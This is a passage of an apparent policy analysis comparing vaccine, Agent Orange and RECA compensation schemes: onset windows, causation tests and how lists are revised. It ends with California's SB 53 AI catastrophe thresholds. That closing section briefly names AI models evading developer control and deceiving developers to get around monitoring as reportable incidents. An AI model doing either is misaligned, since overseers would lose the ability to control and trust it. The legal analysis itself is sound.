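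The special master also relied on research showing that infection is more likely than vaccination to cause the syndrome. That is true in general, and HRSA listed the injury knowing that many of the people it compensated would have fallen ill anyway. If general statistics could rebut a claim, the presumption would protect almost nobody. HHS's case was stronger because it also had a laboratory result, chest X-rays and the views of White's own doctors. White's symptoms began near the end of the window, which probably hurt his case too, since the special master stressed that the infection was much closer to their onset than the vaccination was.

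### Proving an off-list claim

Guillain-Barré syndrome is a listed injury after a seasonal influenza vaccine but not after Tdap, a booster against tetanus, diphtheria and pertussis. In *Winkler v. HHS* (2023), the Federal Circuit therefore held that a man who developed it after a Tdap vaccination had to prove that the vaccine caused it. Someone whose illness began 45 days after an influenza vaccination would also have to prove causation.

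The test comes from *Althen v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2005). Margaret Althen received tetanus and hepatitis A vaccines on March 28, 1997. Eighteen days later she sought treatment for a headache and blurred vision, and within four days she had lost the sight in her right eye. Doctors later diagnosed brain inflammation and damage to the insulation around her nerves. A neurologist testified that the tetanus vaccine caused her illness and that the timing was consistent with this. The special master denied the claim because Althen had no peer-reviewed research linking the vaccine to her illness.

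The Federal Circuit held that the act does not require published research, because it accepts medical opinion as proof. A petitioner must instead show three things:

1. A medical theory explains how the vaccine could cause the injury.
2. A logical sequence of cause and effect shows that it did so in this case.
3. The injury began at a time that fits.

Neither good timing nor ruling out other causes is enough on its own. But the petitioner can use circumstantial evidence, and the court said that Congress wanted close cases to be decided in favor of the injured person. Althen won even though the court acknowledged that medicine had not established that tetanus vaccines cause injuries like hers. The off-list route is therefore more open than a scientific review would be, but an expert's persuasive but mistaken theory can also win compensation.

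The third part of the test decided *De Bazan v. HHS* (2008). Adela Quintana de Bazan received a tetanus-diphtheria vaccine on April 19, 2000, and within about eleven hours she felt soreness and numbness. By May 2 she could not walk without help, and she later became quadriplegic. She had acute disseminated encephalomyelitis, in which the immune system attacks the insulation around nerves in the brain and spinal cord. Nobody disputed that she had met the first two parts of the test, so the remaining question was whether eleven hours was long enough for the vaccine to have caused her illness.

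Her neurologist said it was, and cited published cases. The special master found that none of the cited cases of this disease had begun so soon. Other cited cases involved nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, which have a different kind of insulation. The government's expert testified, based on animal studies, that the immune system would need 10 to 14 days to produce enough of the molecules that do the damage. The special master found this testimony more convincing and denied the claim.

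The Court of Federal Claims thought this put the burden of proof on the wrong party. It reasoned that if the illness began too early for the vaccine to be the cause, something else must have caused it, and HHS has the burden of proving other causes. The Federal Circuit disagreed. The petitioner must first show that the illness began in a period for which it is "medically acceptable to infer causation-in-fact", and an illness can begin too early or too late to meet that requirement. HHS may challenge the petitioner's evidence on timing without naming another cause. It has to prove another cause only if the petitioner satisfies all three parts.

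At that point the petitioner has to show only that the vaccine was a substantial factor, while HHS has to show that something else was the sole substantial factor. If a vaccine and an infection both contributed substantially to an injury, the petitioner should therefore win.

The third part of the *Althen* test in effect sets an onset window for one person. Experts can fit the window to a particular disease and theory, even if HRSA has no window for that disease. But claimants cannot look it up before they file, and another special master who hears different experts may set different limits. The process is also slow. Althen and de Bazan each waited more than five years from filing a petition to the Federal Circuit's decision.

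### How vaccine claims end

Most petitioners now receive money, and few need a ruling on causation. *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025) gives the outcomes of 1,713 petitions that reached a final judgment between June 16, 2024, and November 30, 2025.

| Outcome | Petitions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HHS conceded compensation | 592 | 35% |
| HHS did not concede, and the parties settled | 691 | 40% |
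| HHS did not concede, and the petitioner won compensation without a settlement | 169 | 10% |
| Dismissed | 261 | 15% |

These figures combine claims for listed injuries with off-list claims, so they cannot show how much the presumption improves a petitioner's chances. Many of the conceded claims presumably met the table's terms, but HHS can also concede an off-list claim or dispute a listed one over the date of onset. A special master had to decide who was right in at most a quarter of the petitions, those in the last two rows.

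Settlements allow partial compensation. A petitioner with a 50% chance of winning $200,000 might reasonably accept $100,000. The payment then reflects the strength of the evidence, whereas a presumption gives full compensation to everyone who qualifies and nothing to anyone else.

Pearlman reports that settlements still take a median of 777 days, or just over two years, with a range of 199 days to about ten years. Congress gave special masters 240 days to decide a petition, not counting suspensions. According to Rizek (2025), in *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*, claims generally take two to three years, which HRSA considers faster than other injury litigation. Petitions spend some of that time waiting for an initial review and then for HRSA's medical review, before anyone argues about causation.

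New petitions rose from 1,029 in fiscal year 2022 to 1,300 in 2025, most of them for influenza vaccines. In Pearlman's reporting period, people filed 1,869 petitions, the court decided 1,713, and petitioners withdrew 95, so the backlog grew slightly. Figures from HRSA (2026) imply that about 3,400 of the roughly 30,100 petitions filed since 1988 had no judgment by August 2026, including some that were withdrawn and will never have one.

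Petitioners have won only half of the claims decided over the program's history. The rate is 74 percent for petitions filed from 2006 to 2024 and about 19 percent for the rest, most of which are older. That second group includes thousands of claims that vaccines had caused autism, which special masters rejected. Today's high success rate therefore depends as much on who files as on how generous the rules are.

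### Direct proof for veterans

A veteran's claim to the VA has no opposing party. VA staff help the veteran collect service and medical records, arrange any examination and then decide the claim. To rebut a presumption, the VA needs evidence that supports, on sound medical reasoning, a finding that the disease did not come from service, though the evidence need not be conclusive. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the veteran wins.

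A veteran whose disease is not on the list, or began too late, can try to prove directly that it is connected to their service. The VA once denied this right to veterans exposed to radiation. Clyde Combee, an Army military policeman, reached Nagasaki one to two weeks after the atomic bombing and ate local food and drank local water for ten days. He later had neutropenia, a shortage of a type of white blood cell. Neutropenia was not on the VA's list of radiation diseases, so the VA refused to consider whether radiation had caused it.

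In *Combee v. Brown* (1994), the Federal Circuit held that the VA had to consider Combee's evidence of causation. The VA could reserve the presumption for listed diseases, but Congress had created it to help exposed veterans, and the VA was using it to take away their existing right to prove causation directly. Two months later, Congress confirmed that right by statute, as the VA noted when it revised its rules. The ruling gave Combee only the chance to prove causation, which the court called "a very difficult burden".

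A veteran with late-onset nerve damage faces a lower standard of proof than a vaccine petitioner, who must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury. The veteran can rely on a doctor's opinion that herbicides were "at least as likely as not" the cause, but the doctor has to explain the opinion adequately, and the VA weighs it against the rest of the record.

### GAO's study of the one-year limit

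GAO's *VA Disability* (2022), a study by Congress's auditors, examines claims for the three Agent Orange conditions that must appear within a year. From fiscal year 2003 through 2021, the VA decided claims for these conditions from about 130,000 Vietnam veterans and granted benefits to about 11,000, or 8 percent.

| Condition | Veterans with a decision | Veterans granted benefits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
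| Early-onset peripheral neuropathy | Nearly 115,000 | 9,000 | 8.2% |
| Chloracne | 16,000 | 1,000 | 6.2% |
| Porphyria cutanea tarda | 1,800 | 200 | 11.2% |

Some veterans filed claims for more than one condition. The figures are estimates, because the VA's codes for neuropathy and porphyria also cover other diseases, and GAO had to search the text of decisions to find the relevant claims. The VA has no complete data from before 2003, so the study misses many of the veterans who applied when their memories and records were fresher.

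The low approval rate does not show whether the VA was right to deny these claims. Most of them could be background cases that the window is meant to exclude, since nerve damage is common in older men, often because of diabetes, and GAO found no research suggesting that herbicides cause any of the three conditions years after exposure. But some denials could be wrong, because a veteran whose feet went numb in 1969 may have no way to prove it.

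Veterans' organizations told GAO that many men had not sought treatment after the war because their symptoms were mild or they expected to recover. The VA's manual allows for this, saying that a veteran's own detailed statement about symptoms can count as evidence and that veterans are often the best source on how a condition affected them.

GAO interviewed 11 claims processors, all with at least four years' experience, at three of the 14 offices that handle Agent Orange claims. At two of the offices, staff said they could not grant a claim for one of these conditions without medical documentation from military service or from the year after exposure, even if a VA doctor linked the disease to Agent Orange. These staff were treating the one-year limit, which applies only to the presumption, as a limit on direct proof too. The Federal Circuit had corrected much the same mistake in *Combee*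 28 years earlier.

Staff at two offices also said they could not use a veteran's own account to show that symptoms began within the year. At one office, staff said they could not even use it to justify asking for a medical opinion, and that an unnecessary request might count against them in a quality review. GAO blamed the manual, whose Agent Orange section did not explain what evidence could satisfy the limit. These claims are rare, so processors may have little chance to learn the rule from experience.

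GAO also examined the files for 50 randomly chosen claims, half granted and half denied. In four cases, the VA had initially denied benefits despite a favorable opinion from its own medical examiner. The Board of Veterans' Appeals later overturned three of these denials, and one of its judges called the original decision "clearly and unmistakably erroneous". VA officials told GAO that the examiners had not explained their opinions well enough. Under the manual, staff should have asked the examiners for clarification, but nobody did.

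The files also include three cases in which the Board reversed a denial after veterans had given detailed accounts of early symptoms. In one, the VA's medical examiner had ignored a veteran's description of numbness and tingling during service and relied on the fact that his service medical records did not mention them.

This sample cannot be used to estimate how often staff overlook a medical opinion, whether as 4 in 50 or 4 in 25. GAO selected equal numbers of grants and denials, although the VA denied benefits to more than ten times as many veterans as it approved. The cases that the Board reversed were probably sampled as grants, because the VA's data list a claim as granted once the Board has approved it. GAO also did not judge whether the decisions were correct, and two of the 50 files turned out to concern nerve damage from diabetes.

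The interviews are similarly limited because the 11 participants, about half of them volunteers, came from three large offices and do not represent the whole workforce. The study does establish that experienced staff at more than one office misunderstood the limit, and that the manual did little to correct the misunderstanding. The files make it plausible that such misunderstandings affected real claims. The VA accepted GAO's recommendation to clarify the manual.

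GAO also estimated that removing the limit would cost $16.7 billion to $25.8 billion over ten years. Disability payments make up $12.6 billion to $18.5 billion of this, health care $4.0 billion to $7.1 billion, and administration the rest. Between 130,000 and 217,000 veterans would receive benefits for the conditions in the first year. The range depends mainly on how many veterans have nerve damage (GAO assumed 7.4 to 11.6 percent) and how many of them would apply. The total includes about $3.6 billion in back payments that the VA's lawyers thought the government might not owe.

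Neuropathy accounts for nearly all the disability payments. If herbicides cause it only within weeks or months, as the evidence suggests, most of that money would go to veterans whose nerve damage has another cause. Correcting the manual would do more for the people the current rule was meant to cover, because it would help those who fell ill within the year prove it.

### RECA's closed list

RECA leaves much less to dispute. The Justice Department does not ask what caused a downwinder's cancer, so a history of smoking does not defeat a claim for lung cancer. The department must also give the claimant the benefit of any reasonable doubt about whether the claim meets the act's requirements.

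That rule helps with uncertain facts but cannot change the criteria. Carl, the hypothetical Utah resident, loses because his thyroid cancer clearly appeared two years too early. If it had appeared about five years after he arrived, and the surviving records did not show whether it began before or after the five-year mark, he should get the benefit of the doubt.

A downwinder with kidney cancer has no claim under RECA, even with a perfect dose record and a persuasive expert, because the fallout list does not include that disease. A refused claimant can appeal and then ask a federal court to review the decision, but the court applies the same list. An ordinary lawsuit is not a realistic alternative either, because the government won the fallout cases on immunity.

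### Speed and error

| | Vaccine program | Agent Orange claims | RECA fallout claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A special master, with HHS as the opposing party | VA staff | The Justice Department |
| What can rebut causation inside the window | Proof that an unrelated cause was solely responsible | Affirmative evidence against a connection with service | Nothing, apart from the exclusion for some liver cancers |
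| What a claimant must prove outside the window or list | Causation is more likely than not | Causation is at least as likely as not | No route |

RECA's design should be the fastest, and it has a twelve-month limit on decisions, while vaccine claims usually take two to three years. But this comparison exaggerates the benefit of a closed list, because RECA pays most claimants fixed sums, while a vaccine award may require estimates of lost earnings and lifelong care even when HHS concedes the claim. RECA also has a backlog despite its simple rules. GAO studied accuracy, so its report can't be used to compare the VA's speed.

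The windows also differ in how precise a date they require. RECA's intervals are two and five years long, and a cancer diagnosis usually leaves a dated record, so an error of a few weeks seldom affects the result. The vaccine table may require the exact day on which an unrecorded pain began. The VA's one-year limit is longer, but the year in question ended half a century ago.

RECA is the strictest of the three for people outside its limits, because they cannot qualify however good their evidence is. The vaccine program gives them a real chance if they can find an expert and wait several years. The veterans' rules as written are even more generous, but the route for claims outside the limits helps only if the staff who decide claims know it exists.

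The designs also differ in how many unrelated cases they pay for. RECA and the Agent Orange presumptions filter out few, because RECA allows almost no rebuttal of fallout claims and the VA can rebut claims but seldom has the evidence to do so. The vaccine program can remove some background cases without shortening the window. With one Guillain-Barré case caused by the vaccine for every 1.64 background cases, the attributable fraction was 38 percent. If HHS could prove an infection in half of the background cases and in none of the vaccine-caused cases, 0.82 background cases would remain for each vaccine-caused case, and the fraction would rise to 1 / 1.82, or 55 percent.

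The gain would be smaller in practice, because some people injured by the vaccine will also have had an infection and may lose their claims because of it. Rebuttal works best when other causes leave evidence, such as bacteria in the lungs. Fallout cancer cases rarely have such evidence, so letting the government argue for other causes would add delay and remove few cases that fallout didn't cause.

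## Changing the list and the window

HHS can change the Vaccine Injury Table by regulation. The VA can change the veterans' lists the same way, under a review process that Congress has replaced once. Only Congress can change RECA.

| | Vaccine Injury Table | Veterans' lists | RECA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | The HHS Secretary or Congress | The VA Secretary or Congress | Congress |
| Evidence | Scientific studies, with advice from a commission | Until 2015, a report from the National Academy of Sciences; since 2022, the VA's own review | No set requirement |
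| Deadline for a decision | None for changing an injury; two years for adding a newly recommended vaccine | Until 2015, 60 days after the Academy's report; since 2022, 160 days after an internal recommendation | None |
| People already covered | A change applies only to later petitions | Veterans keep their compensation if the VA removes the disease | Claimants have already received a lump sum |

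### How HHS revises the vaccine table

The HHS Secretary can add injuries to the Vaccine Injury Table, delete them and change their onset windows, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026). The Secretary must first give the Advisory Commission on Childhood Vaccines, a panel of health professionals, lawyers and members of the public, at least 90 days to consider the proposal. The public then gets at least 180 days to comment, so a change takes at least nine months. Anyone harmed by the change can probably challenge it in court.

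Members of the public can also petition for a change. Barkoff, Goldman and colleagues (2026), who are public health and law scholars, explain that the Secretary must refer a petition to the commission unless it is "clearly frivolous". The Secretary must then begin a rulemaking or publish reasons for refusing. In 2019, HHS published its reasons for refusing to add autism, asthma and tic disorders.

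A change to the Vaccine Injury Table that helps petitioners can also cover past injuries. Congress gave people who newly qualify two years to file if the injury occurred no more than eight years before the change. For example, the rule that added shoulder injury took effect on March 21, 2017. Someone hurt by a flu shot in October 2010 had already missed the ordinary 36-month filing deadline, but could file until March 2019.

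### The 1995 rule

Congress's original table listed residual seizure disorder under the pertussis vaccine. A child qualified if their first seizure without a high fever came within three days of vaccination and at least two more such seizures came within a year. In 1991 the Institute of Medicine found too little evidence to show that the vaccine caused lasting neurological damage. HHS proposed a revision in 1992 and removed the disorder from the pertussis entry effective March 10, 1995.

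The same rule narrowed the definition of encephalopathy. Congress had defined it as any significant acquired abnormality, injury or impairment of the brain. HHS replaced this with a much stricter test that requires, for an infant, at least 24 hours of significantly reduced consciousness. The three-day window for the pertussis vaccine stayed the same, but the new test excluded many children who fell ill within it.

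Suppose two babies had identical seizures the day after a pertussis vaccination, and neither lost consciousness for long. A family that filed on March 9, 1995, would have had a presumption of causation, while one that filed on March 13, after the rule changed, would have had to prove causation. In *Terran v. HHS* (1999), which involved a child with seizures whose family had filed under the new rule, the Federal Circuit upheld the Secretary's power to make such changes.

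Over the following years, the program went from deciding mostly claims for listed injuries to deciding mostly off-list claims. One reason was the 1995 rule, which took the presumption away from the kind of claim that had dominated the program's early years. Another was that HHS added several vaccines to the table without listing any injury for them.

The rule had a respectable scientific basis, but it also helped HHS, which is the opposing party in every vaccine claim. HHS can improve its chances in future cases by shortening the list. Public comment and court review limit that power but do not remove the conflict of interest.

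### Adding shoulder injury and trying to remove it

HHS took almost five years to add shoulder injury to the table after the Institute of Medicine published its review of vaccine injuries in 2012. Nine HHS working groups reviewed the Institute's conclusions on 158 vaccine-injury pairs, and the commission discussed their proposals at several meetings. HHS published a proposed rule in 2015 and the final rule in January 2017.

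Petitions to the program averaged 466 a year from fiscal year 2005 to 2014 and 1,238 a year from 2015 to 2025, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organization. KFF suggests that the wider table may explain some of the increase. The wider table cannot explain all of the increase, because the second period began two years before the rule took effect.

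In 2020 HHS proposed to take shoulder injury and fainting off the table again. HRSA gave four main reasons in a draft:

- Good injection technique prevents most shoulder injuries, and no-fault compensation weakens the incentive to take care.
- The act covers injuries "associated with" a vaccine, which HRSA read as excluding injuries that come from the needle.
- Shoulder claims had cost the program's trust fund about $119 million in four years, and adults had filed more than 99 percent of them, although Congress had been concerned mainly with children.
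- Opponents of vaccination cited the program's total payments as evidence that vaccines are unsafe.

All of these reasons are consistent with injections injuring shoulders, and HRSA cited newer research that attributed the injuries to poor technique. The proposal was about who should pay. HRSA expected injured people to sue in state court instead, where they would have had to prove causation. The argument about incentives has some force, because a pharmacist who injects too high pays nothing when the program compensates the patient. The financial argument is weaker, because shoulder claims cost about $30 million a year, while the trust fund earned $169 million in interest alone in fiscal year 2025, by KFF's figures.

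The commission opposed the change but had no power to stop it, and HHS published the final rule on January 21, 2021, the day after President Trump's first term ended. The new administration delayed the rule and rescinded it in April, before it had taken effect, partly because removing the protection might discourage people from giving vaccines during the COVID-19 campaign. No petitioner lost the presumption, but that outcome depended on the timing of an election.

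### Pressure to expand the table in 2025 and 2026

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became HHS Secretary in 2025, wants the program to cover more injuries. KFF Health News' *Inside the High-Stakes Battle Over Vaccine Injury Compensation* reports that he has suggested adding autism, or widening the definitions of encephalopathy and encephalitis so that autism cases would qualify. The 1995 rule also changed which cases qualified through definitions, but it narrowed them.

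Research has found no link between vaccines and autism, which begins before birth. On that evidence, the attributable fraction is zero however short the window. A short window would also do little to limit claims, because parents often notice the first signs at about the age when children are vaccinated. One analysis put the initial cost of compensation at nearly $100 billion, for up to 48,000 children with profound autism at $2 million each. The trust fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025, enough for about 2,300 such awards.

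Kennedy had also dismissed at least half of the commission's members by January 2026, according to a letter from Democratic lawmakers (Office of Sen. Warren, 2026). The commission only advises, so replacing its members doesn't change the table, but it does make the commission less useful as a check, since the person proposing a change can choose who reviews it.

On March 20, 2026, the lawyer Aaron Siri petitioned Kennedy on behalf of the Informed Consent Action Network, an anti-vaccine group, to add more than 300 injuries to the table. Insurance Journal's *RFK Allies Petition to Add More Than 300 Injuries* (2026) says the table currently lists 47. KFF counts 14, so the higher figure presumably includes the same injury listed under different vaccines. Siri had worked for Kennedy's presidential campaign, but said he had not coordinated the petition with anyone in the government. He gave 60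 days' notice that he would sue if Kennedy did not begin to amend the table.

Siri relied on the Institute of Medicine's 2012 review and on the leaflets that manufacturers supply with vaccines. He argued that an injury is "associated with" a vaccine once the government has commissioned a study of it and the study has not ruled out a link. HRSA had used the same phrase in 2020 to argue for a shorter table. Under Siri's reading, the review's most common finding, that the evidence was inadequate to decide, would become a reason to add an injury to the table. Officials would also have a reason not to investigate suspected injuries, since each investigation could add one to the list.

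Barkoff and colleagues urged Kennedy to reject the petition because HHS had already considered the 2012 review, and because the leaflets list events people have reported voluntarily, usually with a warning that the reports may not establish a causal relationship. They also said HHS has consistently required scientific evidence of a "causal association" before adding an injury. That overstates how strict HHS has been, since it listed Guillain-Barré syndrome for seasonal influenza vaccines without evidence that current ones cause it. But HHS could at least cite the link between the syndrome and the 1976 swine flu vaccine, and it set a time limit for onset.

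PFID (2026), a campaign group on infectious disease, says in a letter signed by dozens of health organizations that the petition would set no time limits. An adult who developed multiple sclerosis could attribute it to a childhood vaccination decades earlier. Guillain-Barré syndrome illustrates the effect on accuracy. At one excess case per million doses and 15 background cases per million people a year, a 20-year window would include 300 background cases for each excess case. The attributable fraction would fall from 38 percent to 1 / 301, or 0.3 percent.

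HHS did not respond to reporters' questions about the petition in March, and by early May it had taken no official step to change the table. CIDRAP's *HHS launches new major vaccine injury initiative* describes Kennedy's October announcement of a research clinic for vaccine injuries and payments to doctors who report suspected cases. The announcement did not change the table. More reports could help researchers spot a new problem, but no number of reports can show that a vaccine caused it without a comparison group.

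### A separate table for COVID-19 vaccines

Claims over COVID-19 vaccines go to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which covers products used in public health emergencies. HHS staff decide these claims without a judge. COVID-19 vaccines have no injury table, so each claimant must prove causation. By March 2026 the program had found 95 of 6,827 decided claims eligible, or 1.4 percent.

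HHS now plans a table of presumed injuries, with a time frame for each. Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table* (2026) reports that HHS scheduled the proposed rule for November 2026 and expected comments to close in January 2027. No news reports of a published proposal had appeared by early December.

The Secretary has more freedom to change this table than the older one, because the law requires neither an advisory commission nor a comment period. The evidence must be "compelling, reliable, valid, medical, and scientific", which sounds stricter than any standard in the vaccine act. But Richard Hughes, a lawyer who used to work on the older program, warned that Kennedy might make an unsound decision and then argue that no court could review it. Hughes also saw a benefit in having a table. Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, is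 a recognized rare effect of mRNA vaccines, and a presumption with a short window could spare each patient from having to prove that the vaccine caused it.

Some claimants want COVID-19 vaccines in the older program instead. The vaccine act gives the Secretary two years to add a vaccine after the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends it for routine use in children. Materese (2026) told a federal court in Florida that the deadline had long passed, in *Response in Opposition re Motion to Dismiss*. HHS replied that she was asking the court to bypass the rulemaking process. Another plaintiff, Paul Brundage, has argued on appeal that citizens must be able to enforce the deadline, according to his lawyers at mctlaw. Even if these plaintiffs win, Congress would have to tax the vaccine before coverage could begin.

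Congress itself could also move the claims. In CIDRAP's *It's time to fix vaccine injury compensation*, law professor Dorit Reiss supports a bipartisan bill that would do so, add special masters, and extend the filing deadline from three years to five. The longer deadline would help people who were slow to connect an illness with a vaccination, but the bill would not change any onset window.

### Veterans' diseases after 2015

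Under the Agent Orange Act, the VA Secretary had to make a decision within a set time after each Academy report. That duty expired in September 2015. The reports continued, but nobody had to act on them.

The Academy's first report after that date came in March 2016. In it, the Academy raised hypothyroidism (an underactive thyroid) and bladder cancer to limited or suggestive evidence of an association. It had put bladder cancer in the category for evidence of *no* association in 1993. It also concluded that the VA should treat parkinsonism, a group of conditions with symptoms similar to those of Parkinson's disease, in the same way as the disease itself. The VA did not list any of the three. Congress added them in a defense bill that it passed over President Trump's veto on January 1, 2021, almost five years after the report, and adding hypertension took almost four years.

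Diabetes, by contrast, had joined the list the year after the Academy's review, though the VA itself had requested that review. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that the deadline mattered at least as much as the evidence. Veterans with bladder cancer had no presumption until Congress acted, and some presumably died before then.

The PACT Act of August 2022 added hypertension and a blood disorder that can precede multiple myeloma to the list. It also created a process for every kind of toxic exposure in military service, including smoke from burn pits. The VA must publish its plans for review each year and invite comments. Its staff evaluate a disease and make a recommendation within 120 days, and the Secretary then has 160 days to decide. If the Secretary refuses, the Secretary must publish the reasons.

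Under the new process, the VA does the evaluation itself, although it can still ask the Academy for help. The Secretary again has a deadline but has more freedom in deciding, because the act replaces the positive-association test with a list of factors to weigh. These include scientific studies, the rate at which veterans file claims for a disease, how rare the disease is and any time frame in which it must appear.

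The VA used this process in January 2025 for veterans exposed to fine particles in the Middle East, Afghanistan and other deployment areas. It listed leukemias, multiple myeloma, two related blood disorders and cancers of the bladder and urinary tract. These rules took effect before the public had commented on them, and they did not change the Agent Orange list.

Veterans' presumptions are also easier to extend than to withdraw. Under the 1991 act, a veteran who already receives compensation keeps it even if the VA removes the disease from the list, which protects people who have planned their lives around a monthly payment. When the VA adds an Agent Orange disease, a court settlement in the *Nehmer* case requires it to reopen many old denials and pay from the date of the original claim. This makes each addition more expensive, and so gives the VA a reason to hesitate.

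### RECA's lapse and revival

No agency can add a disease or a county to RECA, however good the evidence. Congress did not act on the National Research Council's 2005 advice to replace the geographic test, and for another 20 years it made no major change to who qualified.

Congress also has to keep renewing RECA. It extended the program for two years in 2022, and in March 2024 the Senate voted 69 to 30 to expand it. The House never took up the Senate's bill, and the act expired that June. For the next 13 months, a Utah resident with a newly diagnosed cancer could not file a claim, although what scientists knew about fallout had not changed. Congress revived the program in July 2025 in a large tax and spending law.

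The revived RECA will stop accepting claims after December 31, 2027. The act sets no formal latest-onset limit for fallout cancers, but the filing deadline works as one for anyone who falls ill after it. A downwinder diagnosed in November 2027 can receive $100,000, while one diagnosed in February 2028 will receive nothing. A downwinder born in 1961 will be 66 at the deadline, with many of the years of highest cancer risk still ahead.

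The pending Radiation Exposure Compensation Reauthorization Act of 2026 would extend the deadline by 15 years, to the end of 2042. A summary from the Office of Rep. Moylan (2026), the bill's sponsor, says it would also raise all payments to $150,000, cover more diseases and places, and apply the wider criteria retroactively from July 1, 2025, so that people with open claims would not have to start again. Claimants could use affidavits where government records are missing, according to Exchange Monitor's *House bill would broaden RECA eligibility, raise compensation and extend program* (2026).

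The bill would also let people petition for new classes of claimant and let the President decide whether to add them. That would make RECA easier to revise than the vaccine table in one respect, since the summary mentions no scientific review. A President could act quickly on good evidence about a neglected town, but could also add a town to win votes in a closely contested state.

### How easy revision should be

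An agency that can change a list by regulation can follow new evidence, as HHS did in 1995 and 2017. But HHS also used that power to try to remove shoulder injury for reasons that had little to do with causation, and petitioners now see a chance to have 300 injuries added at once. No Secretary can rewrite RECA, but Congress left known faults in it for decades and then let it lapse.

However, politics still affects lists that are hard to revise. In 2025, Congress chose which states and ZIP Codes to add to RECA, and its choices followed the bargaining over a spending bill more closely than any map of radiation doses. Making a list hard to revise makes political changes rarer, but it also makes mistakes last longer. The leukemia exclusion for children near Manhattan Project waste, which looks like a drafting accident, will stand until Congress amends the law.

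The vaccine table's procedure has so far held up fairly well. The nine months of review make sudden changes difficult, and that delay helped save the presumption for shoulder injuries. Courts have also enforced procedure. In March 2026 a federal court suspended a new childhood vaccination schedule, partly because the CDC had bypassed its usual advisory committee. But a court that finds a procedural fault can only require the Secretary to repeat the process properly, and a determined Secretary with a full term ahead has time to do that.

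The Agent Orange Act handled evidence better. Congress wrote the test into the statute, the National Academy of Sciences assessed the science, and the Secretary had to respond to its report by a fixed date. The Secretary could disagree with the Academy but could not dismiss its committee. The main flaw was that Congress set an end date for this arrangement even though veterans were still developing diseases.

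A legislature could combine these features by letting an agency revise the list and the windows under a statutory test, with reviewers the agency cannot remove. Each change should apply only to future claims unless it helps claimants. These rules would make a decision unsupported by the evidence easier to recognize and challenge in court. They would not prevent bad decisions, because someone still has to judge evidence that is often thin, and a generous test will let in weak cases.

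## What AI catastrophe thresholds say about delayed harm

The main American AI catastrophe thresholds set a number of victims and a sum of money, but no period within which the harm must appear. RECA's rule for fallout cancers has no latest-onset limit either, but it does have a list of diseases, an earliest-onset limit and a presumption of causation. The AI thresholds have none of these, so someone would have to work out which late deaths to attribute to an event. The closest precedent for timing a whole disaster is a 1968 nuclear regulation, which counts deaths and hospital admissions for only 30 days.

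### California's definition

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that develop "frontier models", meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The act defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property losses above $1 billion (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in the AGORA database of AI laws).

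The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

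The deaths must arise from the incident but need not happen during it, so a death decades later could count. The word "foreseeable" sets no time limit either, because a developer can foresee that a carcinogen will kill people in 30 years. The act does not define "serious injury", so it is unclear whether someone who has absorbed a dangerous dose but still feels well has been injured.

"Materially contribute" is a fairly loose causal standard. It allows for other causes, such as a criminal's use of the model. The act excludes harm from a model combined with other software only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. But the act creates no presumption of causation, so anyone who relies on a late death would have to show that the model contributed to it.

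### Forecasting harm and counting it

SB 53 uses the same threshold in two definitions. In the definition of catastrophic risk, it covers possible harm that a developer has to forecast, and in the definition of a "critical safety incident", it covers past harm that someone has to count. The table sorts the act's main duties by whether they involve possible or past harm. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

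| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | A forecast |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments by the time a new model is deployed | Large frontier developers | A forecast |
| Send the state summaries of the risk from internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | A forecast |
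| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | A forecast |
| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it | All frontier developers | An event |
| Alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | All frontier developers | An event and a short-term forecast |

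A forecast of deaths has to specify how far ahead it looks. Suppose a model could help someone put a slow-acting carcinogen into a city's water, exposing 20,000 people, and one in 200 of them would eventually die of a resulting cancer. The expected toll is 100 deaths, about twice the threshold. But if these cancers take at least five years to appear, a developer that looks only three years ahead would expect no deaths.

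SB 53 lets large developers define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and does not specify how far ahead they must look for harm. Its wording favors counting delayed deaths, because a risk of 100 deaths exceeds its threshold of 50 whenever the deaths occur. The choice of time horizon may seldom matter in practice, because a model that can give expert help with a slow poison can probably help with a fast one too. It would then count as a catastrophic risk however far ahead the developer looks.

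Slow harm causes more trouble once an attack has happened. SB 53 treats four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
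4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A single injury is enough for stolen weights or loss of control to qualify as an incident, and deception qualifies without any injury. Only the second kind of incident may require a count of victims.

Suppose the water attack happens in March 2027 and the developer discovers in May that its model helped. The attacker used an ordinary account, and the model neither escaped control nor deceived anyone, so only the second kind of incident could apply. On a narrow reading, the risk materializes only when more than 50 people have died or fallen seriously ill, which might not happen until the 2040s. On a wide reading, it materialized when the attack first did any harm, such as contaminating the water system, if the toll will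 probably pass 50.

The wide reading would require a report in 2027, while doctors could still regularly screen the people exposed. It also fits the act's purpose better, since the legislature wrote in its findings that timely reports should keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". But this reading makes the duty to report depend on a forecast, and a developer facing a penalty would argue for the narrow one.

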